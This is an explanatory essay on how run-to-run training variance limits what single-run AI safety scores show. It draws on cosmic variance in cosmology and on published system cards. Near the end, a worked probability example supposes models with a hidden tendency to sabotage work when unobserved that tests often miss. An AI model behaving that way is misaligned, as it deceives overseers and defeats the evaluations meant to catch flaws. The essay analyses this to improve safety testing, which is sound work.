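# Seed-to-seed variance in frontier AI training: what safety measurements from a single run can show

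## How one training recipe produces different models

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step using enormous amounts of data. The process is partly random, so training twice in the same way produces two different models, which may perform similarly on average but answer particular questions differently. Researchers who work with small models can repeat the training and measure how much the models disagree. A frontier developer normally trains its largest model once, tests that model for safety and publishes the results. The question is what those results are evidence about. Cosmologists face a similar difficulty because they have only one universe to observe. They separate errors that more observation can reduce from errors that it can't. It is an open question whether their reasoning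 also applies to AI safety tests.

A recipe is the data, architecture, settings and order of stages that a developer fixes before training. A run is one execution of a recipe, or of one of its stages, and produces one set of weights. A safety score is any number from a safety test, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives a typical example. Testers sent Fable 5.1 single harmful requests in seven languages, across 16 policy areas, with no additional instructions. It responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time, plus or minus 0.73 points. Anthropic ran the test on the final snapshot, meaning the weights as they stood when training ended. Because every answer came from one set of weights, the 0.73-point margin cannot include any difference between that set and the one a second training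 run would have produced.

### Two stages, and where chance enters

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast general collection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this stage as often the most demanding in computation and data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also stresses how much of both it requires. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour through fine-tuning on example conversations and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Developers do much of their explicit safety training in this second stage, though the choice of pretraining data also affects how a model tends to behave.

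Before pretraining begins, developers draw the model's starting weights at random, because units that all started alike would all learn the same thing. The model then trains on small batches of text in a shuffled order, and each batch changes the weights slightly. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so it fixes choices like these.

Post-training also shuffles its data. If developers fine-tune through an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, those weights need starting values too. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the update makes the better ones more likely. Unlike in pretraining, the model partly generates its own training data, and that data varies between runs because the answers are sampled at random.

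*WinDOM* (2026), a study of small models that operate computer screens, isolates this stage. Its three reinforcement-learning runs all started from a byte-identical model. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts were used for training, their order, and the sampling of answers. Testing involved no randomness, so any difference between the final scores came from training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) kept the training examples and settings fixed and varied the order of the examples, the adapter's starting weights and the sampled answers together. The models' measured political leanings still varied with the seed.

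The last source of variation is arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Large training jobs spread their sums over many chips working in parallel, and the order of addition varies between executions. No seed controls this. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that in the software library its experiments used, the only option was to switch the variation off, which reduced speed by roughly 15%. In the experiments of *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), these small differences were enough to make weights trained on graphics chips diverge within 100 steps with everything else held constant, while training on ordinary processors produced models with identical predictions. These networks were far smaller than today's, but the results show that a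 rerun with the same seed can produce a different model.

Adding up the variance from each source of chance mostly doesn't give the total variance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared three sets of five models, each model with 300 million parameters (weights). One set varied both the starting weights and the data order, one varied only the starting weights, and one varied only the order. The standard deviation of the final loss, the model's error at predicting text, was 0.0082 with both varying, 0.0076 with only the starting weights and 0.0072 with only the order. If the two variances had added, the standard deviation with both varying would have been about 0.0105. With only five models per set, each measured standard deviation could easily be off by a third, but *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports the same pattern in image generators. Three sources of chance produced standard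 deviations of 0.336, 0.294 and 0.221 in an image-quality score when each varied alone, and 0.438 when all varied at once, compared with about 0.50 if the variances had added.

One recipe probably produces different models because training amplifies small disturbances. A single change to the starting weights, data order or rounding is enough to make a run develop differently, and a second change then has less effect. There is therefore little point in estimating the variance from each source separately, and one estimate per training stage is enough.

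### Splitting a score into parts

That gives the following decomposition:

score = recipe average + pretraining-run effect + post-training-run effect + measurement noise

The recipe average is the mean true score over all the models the recipe could have produced. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT, an early Google language model, 25 times and summarised it with the same quantity, the average over seeds. The pretraining-run effect is the difference between the recipe average and the average true score of all the finished models that could be built on this particular base model. The post-training-run effect is the difference between that second average and the true score of the finished model the developer actually has. Measurement noise is the error in estimating that true score from a finite number of prompts and sampled answers.

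If the parts are independent, their variances add:

variance of the score = pretraining-run variance + post-training-run variance + measurement variance

Post-training effects are defined to average to zero within each base model, so they cannot be correlated with the pretraining effect, even if they vary more for some base models than for others. The run-to-run spread is the square root of the sum of the two effects' variances. It is the standard deviation we would see across many runs of the same recipe if we knew every model's true score.

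In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 finished models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs on each dataset and two post-training runs on each base model. They sampled 20 answers from every model to each prompt. Because they had repeats at each level, they could separate how much the data, the base model and the post-training seed each contributed to the variation in how often models comply with jailbreaks (prompts that wrap a harmful request in a trick).

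Now suppose a developer wants the recipe average and can afford *m* pretraining runs with *k* post-training runs on each. The variance of its estimate is

pretraining-run variance ÷ *m* + post-training-run variance ÷ (*m* × *k*) + measurement variance of the combined score

Using more prompts and sampled answers shrinks only the measurement term. Repeating post-training on one base model also shrinks the post-training term. Only more pretraining runs shrink the pretraining term, so with *m* = 1 it stays the same however large *k* gets and however many prompts the testers send. Chang and colleagues report that estimating a recipe's average jailbreak compliance from one model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. Using three pretraining runs with one post-training run each reduced it to 1.99, which is 3.44 divided by the square root of three.

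The error bars usually reported with test results cover only measurement error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing fine-tuning recipes on the unstated assumption that running the same recipe twice would give the same score. When the researchers varied the seed, the variation from training was roughly twice as large as the error bar they would normally have quoted.

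### Measurement noise in a finished model

The measurement term itself has two components. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises because the test contains these questions and not some other equally good set. Their variances add as well. Averaging many answers per question wears down the prediction noise and leaves the data noise where it was, and only a larger set of questions reduces that. In Wang's example, a model that gets half of a 164-question test right has a standard error of about 4 points. Data noise is also easy to miss. If a developer scores ten models on the same prompts, an unusually easy set lifts all ten together, and comparing the models with one another won't reveal it. (Wang files training seeds under prediction noise. Keeping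 them apart matters when the developer has only one run.)

The most detailed illustration for safety tests is Larsen (2026), *The Instability of Safety*, which first appeared in December 2025. Larsen tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from two public test sets. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. The sampling seeds fix the random draws a trained model makes while it writes an answer. Larsen did not retrain any of the models, so the study provides no information about variation between training runs.

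Another language model then labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers, though many of the changes were only between refusals and partial answers. The average over the four models was 24.9%, which falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the most likely to receive mixed labels. Some of the variation comes from the labelling model. For the two models whose answers a second judge also labelled, keeping only the answers on which both judges agreed cut the share of prompts with mixed labels from 26.8% to 17.5%. Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12% of prompts changed label, which Larsen attributes to both hardware rounding and judge error.

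A model's overall refusal rate can stay stable even when its answers to many individual prompts flip. Suppose a model wavers on a quarter of the 876 prompts, or 219, and in the worst case is equally likely to refuse or comply with each. Repeating the whole test with one answer per prompt would then move the overall refusal rate by a standard deviation of only about 0.8 percentage points, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. With ten answers per prompt, the standard deviation would fall below 0.3 points. Prediction noise is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model will refuse one specific request, but it is the easiest error to remove from an overall safety score.

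### Three things a score may describe

How much the remaining terms matter depends on whether the score is meant to describe these weights, this recipe, or the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses evidence of each kind to argue that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment it doesn't know about. Separate supporting claims rest on an assessment of the models themselves, on the specific processes that trained them, and on experience with earlier Anthropic models.

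Sellam and colleagues call a statement about one particular set of weights a claim about the artifact. For such a claim, run effects count as part of the model's behavior, which users will encounter, and not as errors. The only error in the score is measurement noise, which a developer can reduce with more testing.

When a claim is about a training recipe, the run effects from pretraining and post-training both count as error. Such claims are common. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two safety-training methods using a pair of models that share architecture, pretraining data and the rest of the post-training recipe, and draws conclusions about the methods. If both models started from the same base model, the pretraining effect largely cancels in the comparison, but their separate post-training effects do not. Comparisons between successive releases are even more exposed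 to run effects. Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate was almost two points below Claude Opus 5's 96.34%, and the published intervals don't overlap, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain the gap. Anthropic traced most of it to requests about illegal substances. That identifies a weakness in this particular trained model, but a second run of the same recipe might or might not have had it.

Forecasts about the next model have the most error. Even if the developer reran the same recipe from the beginning, the old and new models would each have their own run effects, so the variance of the difference between their true scores would be twice the combined run variance. The variance would be smaller if the developer redid only the post-training on the same base model, because both models would share the pretraining effect. Developers nearly always change the recipe between releases, which also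 shifts the recipe average, and repeat runs of the old recipe can't measure that shift.

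## How cosmologists separate sample variance from cosmic variance

Cosmological theories predict averages over many possible universes, but cosmologists can't rerun the universe and have to test those predictions on one. Since the 1980s they have calculated how much error this causes, mainly in studies of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light telescopes can detect.

In the early universe, hot gas scattered light before it could travel far. About 380,000 years after the Big Bang, the gas cooled enough to become transparent, and light from that time now reaches us from every direction as microwaves with an average temperature of 2.725 kelvin. This light comes from a sphere centred on us, which cosmologists call the surface of last scattering. Some parts of the sphere were slightly denser than others, so the temperature varies across the sky by about 70 millionths of a kelvin. The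 COBE, WMAP and Planck satellites have mapped these variations.

In the standard theory, the density differences began as random fluctuations, so the theory can't predict whether a particular spot on the sky is warm or cold, but it predicts how strongly the temperature varies at each angular size. The skies that this process could have produced form an ensemble, and the sky we see is one realisation of it.

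To measure the variation at each size, cosmologists break the map into patterns called spherical harmonics, much as a sound can be broken into pure tones. Each pattern has a number *l*, called the multipole, and its warm and cold regions are about 180/*l* degrees across. The pattern at *l* = 1 has one warm half and one cold half, and comes mostly from our motion through space. The largest patterns that carry information about the early universe are at *l* = 2, the quadrupole. Each multipole has 2*l* + 1 independent patterns, so there are five at *l* = 2 and 2,001 at *l* = 1000. A pattern's amplitude is its strength in the map.

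Across the ensemble, the amplitudes at a given multipole average to zero and have a variance called C_l. The list of these variances is the power spectrum. The theory predicts this spectrum, and cosmologists have to estimate it from the amplitudes in our sky.

### Three errors in one measurement

Instrument noise is random error in the detectors. Better detectors and longer observation reduce it, and cosmologists can check how much is left by comparing independent maps of the same sky. Nofi, Addison and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Full-Sky Low-Multipole Cosmic Microwave Background Temperature Anisotropy*, took three maps from Planck and one from WMAP, removed the microwaves that our galaxy emits, and computed a spectrum from each of the six possible pairs. Noise in one map is unrelated to noise in another, so it mostly averages out when the two are compared. The six spectra agreed closely,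 so instrument noise was minor for the large patterns they studied (*l* below 30).

Sample variance arises when a telescope observes only part of the sky, because that part may happen to vary more or less than the rest. Reducing it requires observing more sky, rather than the same patch for longer. Scott, Srednicki and White (1993), in *"Sample Variance" in Small-Scale CMB Anisotropy Experiments*, drew attention to this error when experiments on small patches were reporting apparently contradictory results. They estimated that, for two of those experiments, it added an uncertainty of 25–30% to the predicted size of the temperature variations, however precise the detectors were.

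Cosmic variance is the error that remains after a perfect measurement of the whole sky. The temperature variations in our sky may be stronger or weaker than the ensemble average, and we can observe only one sky.

Astronomers use these terms inconsistently, and many call both of the last two errors "cosmic variance", a common usage in galaxy surveys. *ELUCID. VI* (2018) applies the term to the error from observing a limited volume of the universe. *A Cosmic Variance Cookbook* (2010) gives a recipe for computing it for a particular survey, with a step for combining widely separated fields. In Scott and colleagues' narrower usage, adding fields reduces sample variance but not cosmic variance.

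### The formula

Kamionkowski and Loeb (1997), in *Getting Around Cosmic Variance*, set out the standard calculation. Suppose a telescope maps the whole sky without noise. At multipole *l* it obtains 2*l* + 1 amplitudes, and the best estimate of C_l is the average of their squares:

estimate of C_l = sum of the squared amplitudes ÷ (2*l* + 1)

If the fluctuations are Gaussian, each amplitude is a draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance C_l. The square of an amplitude then averages C_l, and its fourth power averages 3C_l². The variance of the square is therefore 3C_l² − C_l² = 2C_l². Averaging 2*l* + 1 independent squares divides that variance by 2*l* + 1, which gives

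relative error of C_l = √(2 ÷ (2*l* + 1))

The error is 63% at *l* = 2, 31% at *l* = 10, 10% at *l* = 100 and about 3% at *l* = 1000. Cosmic variance mainly affects the largest patterns, because only a few of them fit on the sky.

Simulations closely match the formula. Nofi and colleagues generated 10,000 simulated skies from the standard theory and measured the overall strength of the fluctuations in each. Multipoles 2 to 5 contain 32 amplitudes, so the formula predicts a scatter of 25%, and the simulations gave about 25%. Multipoles 2 to 29 contain 896 amplitudes, so the predicted scatter is 4.7%, and the simulations gave 4.8%.

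A telescope that sees only part of the sky has fewer independent amplitudes to average, roughly in proportion to the area. The whole sky covers a solid angle of 4π, so for an experiment that covers a solid angle *A*, Scott and colleagues find

variance with partial sky ≈ (4π ÷ *A*) × cosmic variance

Observing only a quarter of the sky therefore quadruples the variance and doubles the error. Three quarters of that larger variance would disappear if the telescope observed the rest of the sky.

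The rule is approximate. Scott and colleagues found that it works well when the patch is several times wider than the distance over which temperatures are correlated. A small patch also provides no direct information about patterns larger than itself, and according to *Cosmic Microwave Background Anisotropy Observing Strategy Assessment*, the estimates for neighbouring multipoles become correlated when part of the sky is missing. The rule is still fairly accurate for modest gaps. In simulations by Nofi and colleagues, hiding 10 to 20% of the sky instead of 1% raised the error in the overall strength from 4.7% to between 5.1 and 5.4%, while the rule predicts 4.9 to 5.2%.

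*Imaging the first light*, a review of microwave background experiments, combines all three errors in a single formula. If *f* is the fraction of the sky observed, it amounts to

relative error of C_l = √(2 ÷ ((2*l* + 1) × *f*)) × (1 + noise power ÷ C_l)

Better detectors and more observing time reduce the noise power towards zero, and covering more sky raises *f* towards one, but none of these changes the number of modes at each multipole, 2*l* + 1.

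### What makes the error computable from one sky

Normally, we need several examples of something to measure how much they differ. Cosmologists have only one sky, but they can still estimate how much skies would differ by using assumptions about how ours arose.

Cosmologists need a theory of the distribution that the amplitudes come from. The 2 in the formula is a property of the bell curve, and a distribution with more extreme values would give a larger number. They also assume statistical isotropy, meaning that the process that made the sky favoured no direction. All 2*l* + 1 amplitudes at one multipole then have the same variance, which can be estimated by averaging their squares. If each of the five quadrupole amplitudes had its own variance, we would have one measurement of each and no way to estimate its error. Finally, they need to know how many amplitudes are independent. The geometry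 of a sphere gives 2*l* + 1 at each multipole, and all of them are independent if the sky is Gaussian and isotropic. If they were correlated, they would contain less information, and the true error would be larger than the formula gives.

Cosmologists can partly test these assumptions on our own sky, because the smaller patterns provide many thousands of amplitudes whose distribution they can check. Adil, Koutras and Bunn (2024), in *Circumventing Cosmic Variance via Remote Quadrupole Measurements*, describe the microwave background as consistent with a Gaussian process over a wide range of angular sizes. They also note that the largest patterns, which provide the fewest amplitudes to test, have several oddities that appear to cast doubt on isotropy or Gaussianity.

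Studies of galaxies often also rely on the ergodic assumption, that averages within one realisation can stand in for averages over the ensemble. The idea comes from statistical physics, where researchers follow a system for a long time and treat its average over time as an average over all its possible states. Cosmologists can't watch the universe long enough to do this, so they average over space. They reason that regions far enough apart developed almost independently, so each serves as a separate sample of the same process.

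Strictly, the ergodic property concerns an average over infinite space, which nobody can take. *Statistical Properties of Cosmological Fluctuations* distinguishes it from the fair sample hypothesis, which concerns finite regions, and argues that cosmologists need something closer to the latter. *Large-Scale Structure of the Universe and Cosmological Perturbation Theory* defines the fair sample hypothesis as the assumption that the observable universe contains enough independent regions to reveal the whole distribution.

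How closely an average over one volume matches the ensemble average depends on the size of the structures being measured. The physicist Steven Weinberg showed that if distant regions are only weakly correlated, the difference between the two averages shrinks at least as fast as *R* to the power −3/2, where *R* is the radius of the volume. This is because the number of independent regions grows as *R* cubed, and the error of an average falls with the square root of that number. Mukherjee and Räsänen (2026), in *Cosmic variance and ergodicity in finite systems with correlations*, object that this result has little bearing on real observations, since the universe has correlations at every size we can observe. They calculated the typical difference between the two averages for the correlation in density between pairs of points, using a volume about as large as the observable universe. The difference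 is negligible for points close together, but it is always larger than the correlation itself for points more than 560 megaparsecs (about 1.8 billion light years) apart.

Mukherjee and Räsänen also show that the variance within one realisation is, on average, smaller than the variance across the ensemble. The shortfall is exactly the square of the typical difference between the realisation's average and the ensemble average. If a whole volume is denser than usual, every part of it shares the excess, so comparing the parts won't reveal it. Galaxy surveyors face the same problem when they split a survey into pieces and measure how much the pieces differ. *ELUCID. VI* notes that this gives only the variance within the survey, not how far the survey as a whole departs from the universe at large.

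For the microwave background, cosmologists mostly avoid this problem. They compare the measured sky directly with the ensemble prediction and take the size of the error from the theory, rather than inferring it from differences between parts of the sky. The accuracy of the error bar therefore depends on the accuracy of the theory.

### The low quadrupole

The quadrupole is the best-known case of a surprising value that we can't explain conclusively by observing one sky. COBE found it weaker than expected in the early 1990s, and WMAP and Planck later found the same. *BeyondPlanck XI. Bayesian CMB analysis with sample-based end-to-end error propagation* (2022) collects the published figures. The standard theory, fitted to Planck's 2018 data, predicts a power of 1,064.7 square microkelvins. Planck measured 299 in its 2013 results and 226 in its 2018 results, and the later figure is 21% of the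 prediction.

A shortfall of 79% is less surprising given an error of 63%, but comparing the two takes some care because the distribution is skewed. An average of five squared amplitudes can't be negative but is occasionally very large, so most skies have a quadrupole somewhat below the ensemble average. Under the standard theory, about 4% of skies would have a quadrupole of 226 or less, and about 8% would have 299 or less.

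Cosmologists have disagreed about how seriously to take this discrepancy. In 2003 the WMAP team estimated a 0.15% chance of such a discrepancy in the largest patterns. *A Maximum Likelihood Analysis of the Low CMB Multipoles from WMAP* reanalysed the data with a better estimator and raised the estimate to a few percent. The WMAP team's final analysis, *Nine-Year Wilkinson Microwave Anisotropy Probe (WMAP) Observations* (2012), places the theoretical value between one and two standard deviations from the measurement and calls this "hardly an unlikely event". Nofi and colleagues put the quadrupole 2.2 standard deviations low.

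Some of the disagreement is over measurements of our own sky. WMAP's estimate of the quadrupole fell from 201 to 151 between its seven-year and nine-year analyses, a change of more than five times the error expected from noise alone. *BeyondPlanck XI* included uncertainty about instrument calibration and emission from our galaxy, and estimated 229 plus or minus 97. Better maps can reduce this kind of uncertainty. Nofi and colleagues used 99% of the sky, where earlier Planck and WMAP analyses had used 86% and 77%, and still found a low quadrupole. They conclude there is essentially no chance that contamination or missing sky explains it.

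A low quadrupole in our sky doesn't settle whether the ensemble average is also low. *BeyondPlanck XI* uses one symbol for the power in our sky and another for the average over all the skies the process could have made. Given the measured sky, it finds a 21.7% probability that the ensemble average is higher than the standard theory predicts. Our quadrupole is therefore quite compatible with the standard theory and an unusual sky, but also with a theory in which large-scale fluctuations are weaker. The WMAP team's *Seven-Year Wilkinson Microwave Anisotropy Probe (WMAP) Observations* (2010) acknowledges that such theories fit the quadrupole's power better, but concludes that this alone can't significantly favour them.

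Any probability like 4% is also hard to interpret because, as Adil and colleagues point out, researchers noticed the oddities in the largest patterns before devising statistics to measure how improbable they were. Any large dataset contains some unlikely features, and a calculation that ignores the others that could have appeared will exaggerate the importance of the one that did. The usual remedy is to choose the test in advance and apply it to new data, but there is almost no new temperature data to collect for the largest patterns, since satellites have already measured nearly the whole sky with little noise.

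### Two partial escapes

Kamionkowski and Loeb proposed using distant galaxy clusters to get new data on the microwave background. Electrons in a cluster's hot gas scatter some of the background light towards us. If the light arriving at the cluster has a quadrupole, the scattered light is polarised, and astronomers can use the strength and direction of the polarisation to work out two components of the quadrupole as seen from the cluster. The surface of last scattering seen from there is centred on the cluster, so it differs from ours. By measuring many clusters, astronomers could learn about the interior of the observable universe as well as the single sphere that we see directly.

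If our sphere has radius *R*, its surface passes through about 4π(*R*/λ)² regions of size λ, but its interior contains about (*R*/λ)³. Measuring the interior could therefore reduce the error to, at best, roughly √(λ/*R*) of its surface-only value. This helps considerably when the regions are small compared with the sphere, but it helps least for the largest structures, where cosmic variance is worst.

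*Analysis of the Kamionkowski-Loeb method of reducing cosmic variance with CMB polarization* notes that Kamionkowski and Loeb did not calculate how much the signals from different clusters would overlap. A nearby cluster has almost the same surface of last scattering as we do, so its quadrupole should closely match ours and add little new information. The signal is also only about one part in 100 million of the background temperature, which was too small for instruments in 1997 to detect.

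Later forecasts are more encouraging. Adil and colleagues considered a theory that weakens the largest fluctuations. Present data support it at only about two standard deviations. They calculated that measuring around 100 clusters across 20% of the sky, each with a signal three times the noise, would improve the constraint by more than three standard deviations. A dense, low-noise survey of the full sky could improve it by more than seven. These calculations are for hypothetical surveys, and they estimate how much information the data would contain without simulating a complete analysis.

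The cluster method can reduce the error but can't eliminate it, because even a perfect set of clusters would belong to one universe. Mukherjee and Räsänen criticise the claim, which they attribute to Kamionkowski and Loeb, that cosmic variance comes from observing at a single position. They argue that it comes from having a single realisation, and that moving the observer doesn't supply another. They calculated what would happen if we could average the microwave background as seen from positions throughout a volume the size of the observable universe. At angles above about 12 degrees, the average would typically still differ from the ensemble value by 10 to 100%, except near angles where the correlation passes through zero and the percentage grows without limit.

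Seljak (2008), in *Extracting primordial non-gaussianity without cosmic variance*, took a different approach, which was to find a quantity that doesn't depend on how strong the fluctuations in our universe happen to be. Galaxies don't follow matter evenly. Where matter is 1% denser than average, one kind of galaxy may be 2% more common and another only 1% more common. These multipliers are called biases. If two kinds of galaxy occupy the same region, then

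excess of the first kind = first bias × excess of matter

excess of the second kind = second bias × excess of matter

Dividing one by the other cancels the excess of matter and leaves the ratio of the biases. That ratio therefore doesn't depend on how large the excess happened to be in our universe.

Cosmologists can use the ratio to test whether the original fluctuations departed slightly from a bell curve, which would help to distinguish theories of the early universe. In one widely studied kind of departure, the long fluctuations change the strength of the short ones. As a result, a galaxy's bias grows towards the largest scales, by an amount that depends on the kind of galaxy. A ratio that changes with scale would be evidence of this effect, because the ratio stays constant if the bell curve is exact.

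The usual method looks for the same effect in the power spectrum of the galaxies, where a single amplitude has a relative error of at least √2, or 141%. Seljak's ratio has no such minimum. Its error depends on how many galaxies the survey contains and on how closely both kinds follow the same matter, and astronomers can reduce the first source of error by observing more galaxies. Seljak estimated that the method would cut the error by a factor of about three for a planned survey of bright red galaxies, provided that a large enough sample of the second kind was available. For an ideal, deeper survey, the factor could reach seven, which would take about 50 times the volume with the usual method. Splitting the planned survey's own galaxies into bright and faint halves would improve precision only slightly, because each half would contain too few galaxies and their biases would be too similar.

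The cancellation works only for questions about the ratio. Once the excess of matter cancels, the measurement contains no information about the average strength of the fluctuations across the ensemble, so it can't show whether the low quadrupole is due to chance.

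## The view that only the released model's own safety matters

Cosmologists face cosmic variance because they measure our sky to learn about the process that made it. A developer about to release a model, however, usually wants to know whether that particular model is safe, and it has that model to test.

On this view, variation between training runs does not count as error in a model's safety score. The argument below is reconstructed from how developers test their models and is not any company's stated position.

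Users meet one set of weights, which the developer copies exactly onto every server. A crash-test laboratory wrecks one car to learn about others from the same production line, so it has to know how much those cars vary. Exact copying removes that step, because the model that testers questioned and the model that answers the public are the same numbers. The harm to expect from a release is then

expected harm = number of requests × chance that these weights answer harmfully × average harm per harmful answer

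and no term in it refers to another run. A second run that would have been more dangerous can't hurt anyone, because nobody trained it. The recipe average could even mislead. If a recipe produces models that refuse 97% of harmful requests on average and this one refuses 94%, users get the 94%.

The developer should therefore spend its money on measuring the model it has. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one such test, run before GPT-5.6 Sol was released in July. The company took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and graded the new answers automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. It also compared Sol's rates with those from a simulation of GPT-5.5, using a significance test that accounts for chance in which answers the simulation sampled. One of only two significant changes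 was a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%. The test can't show whether the new recipe caused that rise or whether another training run would have lacked it. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to release Sol, since users would see the same rise either way.

### Which weights the published scores describe

Anthropic's rule is to test the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise, which fits this view well. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with extra safeguards and Mythos to vetted users with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic followed the same rule in June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it is a standing practice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November release as, again, one underlying model under two names. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review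 of that release's system card, found no meaningful differences between the card's introductory section, where the rule normally appears, and earlier versions.

OpenAI also ties its scores to a version. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the scores published at the launch of earlier models describe the versions tested then, and that its comparison figures for those models may come from later versions and may differ from the launch figures. In July, OpenAI said this was because it is "continually iterating" on its models. One product name can therefore cover several sets of weights over time, and the launch tests may not have covered the weights someone uses months later.

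Even on a single day, a user may use more than one model. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the request went to the most recent Opus model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. A defender of the fixed-weights view can accept all of this, because each set of weights is still fixed while it is in use, and the developer can test each one along with the system that chooses between them. But the developer would have to test again after every update, and some safety tests take panels of experts many hours, so developers have good reason to let a score from one set of weights cover another.

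### Where scores cover other weights

Anthropic does so even before release, in its tests for chemical and biological risk. A model that refuses dangerous requests can look less capable than it is, so Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for help with weapons generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic calls representative. Several of the automated scores for known weapons came from the earlier version too. (In its summary of these risk tests, Anthropic writes that all of them used the final snapshot, which contradicts its own detailed account two pages later.)

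Small differences between versions could matter. Anthropic reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and it treats anything above 0.80 as notable. If the 0.81 came from the earlier snapshot, a score just 0.01 lower on the released model would not count as notable. The decision didn't depend on this difference, because Anthropic already treats models of this class as able to help with known weapons and applies safeguards to match.

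The judgement about novel weapons is less well supported. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed for such work. It ran the automated tests on the final weights, but it also relied on weaknesses found by expert testers, who had mostly used the earlier snapshot. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

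That gap makes a large surprise in the final weights unlikely. The two versions probably share a base model, so they would share its pretraining effect. Anthropic also tests several snapshots during training and considers the trend alongside the release candidate. But repeating a test on one set of weights can't show whether it is "representative" of the other, however narrow the error bar, because it doesn't measure how much the two differ.

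Anthropic also skips some of its most laborious tests for certain models that don't advance the frontier. The skipped tests include uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Anthropic's reason is that the results probably wouldn't change the risk assessment. This prediction may well be right, but it is based largely on older models.

European rules also allow some borrowing. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can work towards compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but they needn't repeat parts of that model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. When they list the risks a model might pose, they must also consider relevant information about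 similar models.

The code relaxes two requirements for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than another. Normally a developer must have independent outside evaluators test its model. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article about the code, a developer can claim an exemption by showing that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, and comparable benchmark performance is one of the criteria. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers needn't publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for such models.

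This makes sense when the new model is a light update of the old one and inherits nearly all of its behaviour. It is harder to justify for a model from a separate training run. Matching benchmark scores show that two models behave alike on the benchmark, but much of the value of outside evaluators is in finding problems the benchmark doesn't cover.

### A flaw that tests can miss

All of these cases require a score measured on one set of weights to hold for other weights. A deeper objection applies even to a developer that tests exactly the weights it releases and never updates them.

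For most scores, knowing about other runs would add very little. Suppose testers measure a model's refusal rate with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, and the true rates of models from the same recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the measurement errors and the true rates both follow bell curves, the best estimate of this model's true rate is a weighted average of its own score and the recipe average, with 2² ÷ (2² + 0.4²), or 96%, of the weight on its own score. For a score like this, considering only the released model is almost exactly right. But the model's own score gets less weight when the measurement is worse, and safety tests are worst at measuring flaws that appear rarely or only in situations the testers didn't think of.

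Suppose that a share *p* of a recipe's runs has some hidden flaw, such as a tendency to sabotage work when nobody seems to be watching. Tests miss the flaw with probability *m*, and sound models always pass. Out of all runs, a share *pm* is flawed and passes, and a share 1 − *p* is sound and passes. So

chance that a model that passed is flawed = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

If tests miss the flaw half the time, a released model that passed them has a 2.6% chance of having the flaw if its recipe has *p* = 5%, and a 17.6% chance if *p* = 30%. The model could have given the same answers to every test question in both cases. The risk differs only because the two recipes produce flawed models at different rates.

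An unreleased model can't harm users, but its test results can change how worried we should be about a released model trained from the same recipe. If the developer doesn't know *p* and considers 5% and 30% equally likely, a released model that has passed the tests has a 9.6% chance of being flawed. If the developer then trains a second model and the tests find the flaw in it, the chance that the released model is flawed rises to 15.2%, even though its weights haven't changed. If the second model passes instead, the chance falls only to 9.1%.

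One can reasonably reply that the formula needs only the developer's estimate, before testing, of how likely this model is to be flawed, and that this estimate need not come from differences between runs. A developer that sees a 30% chance that its recipe puts the flaw into every model, and a 70% chance that it puts the flaw into none, gets the same 17.6% with no run-to-run spread. Other runs are one source of evidence about *p*, alongside knowledge of the training data and methods. I think the spread still isn't an error in the score, but I would concede that the developer can no longer judge from the score alone how likely its own model is to be flawed.

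The same arithmetic applies to the European exemption. If a recipe has *p* = 5%, in-house tests miss half of flawed models, and outside evaluators independently miss a fifth of the remaining flawed models, then a model that passes both has about a 0.5% chance of being flawed. An exempt model that passes only the in-house tests has a 2.6% chance. The evaluators' earlier work largely covers an exempt model that is a light update, because the update probably shares any flaw with the original, but it provides much less evidence about a model from a separate run.

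### How far better tests help

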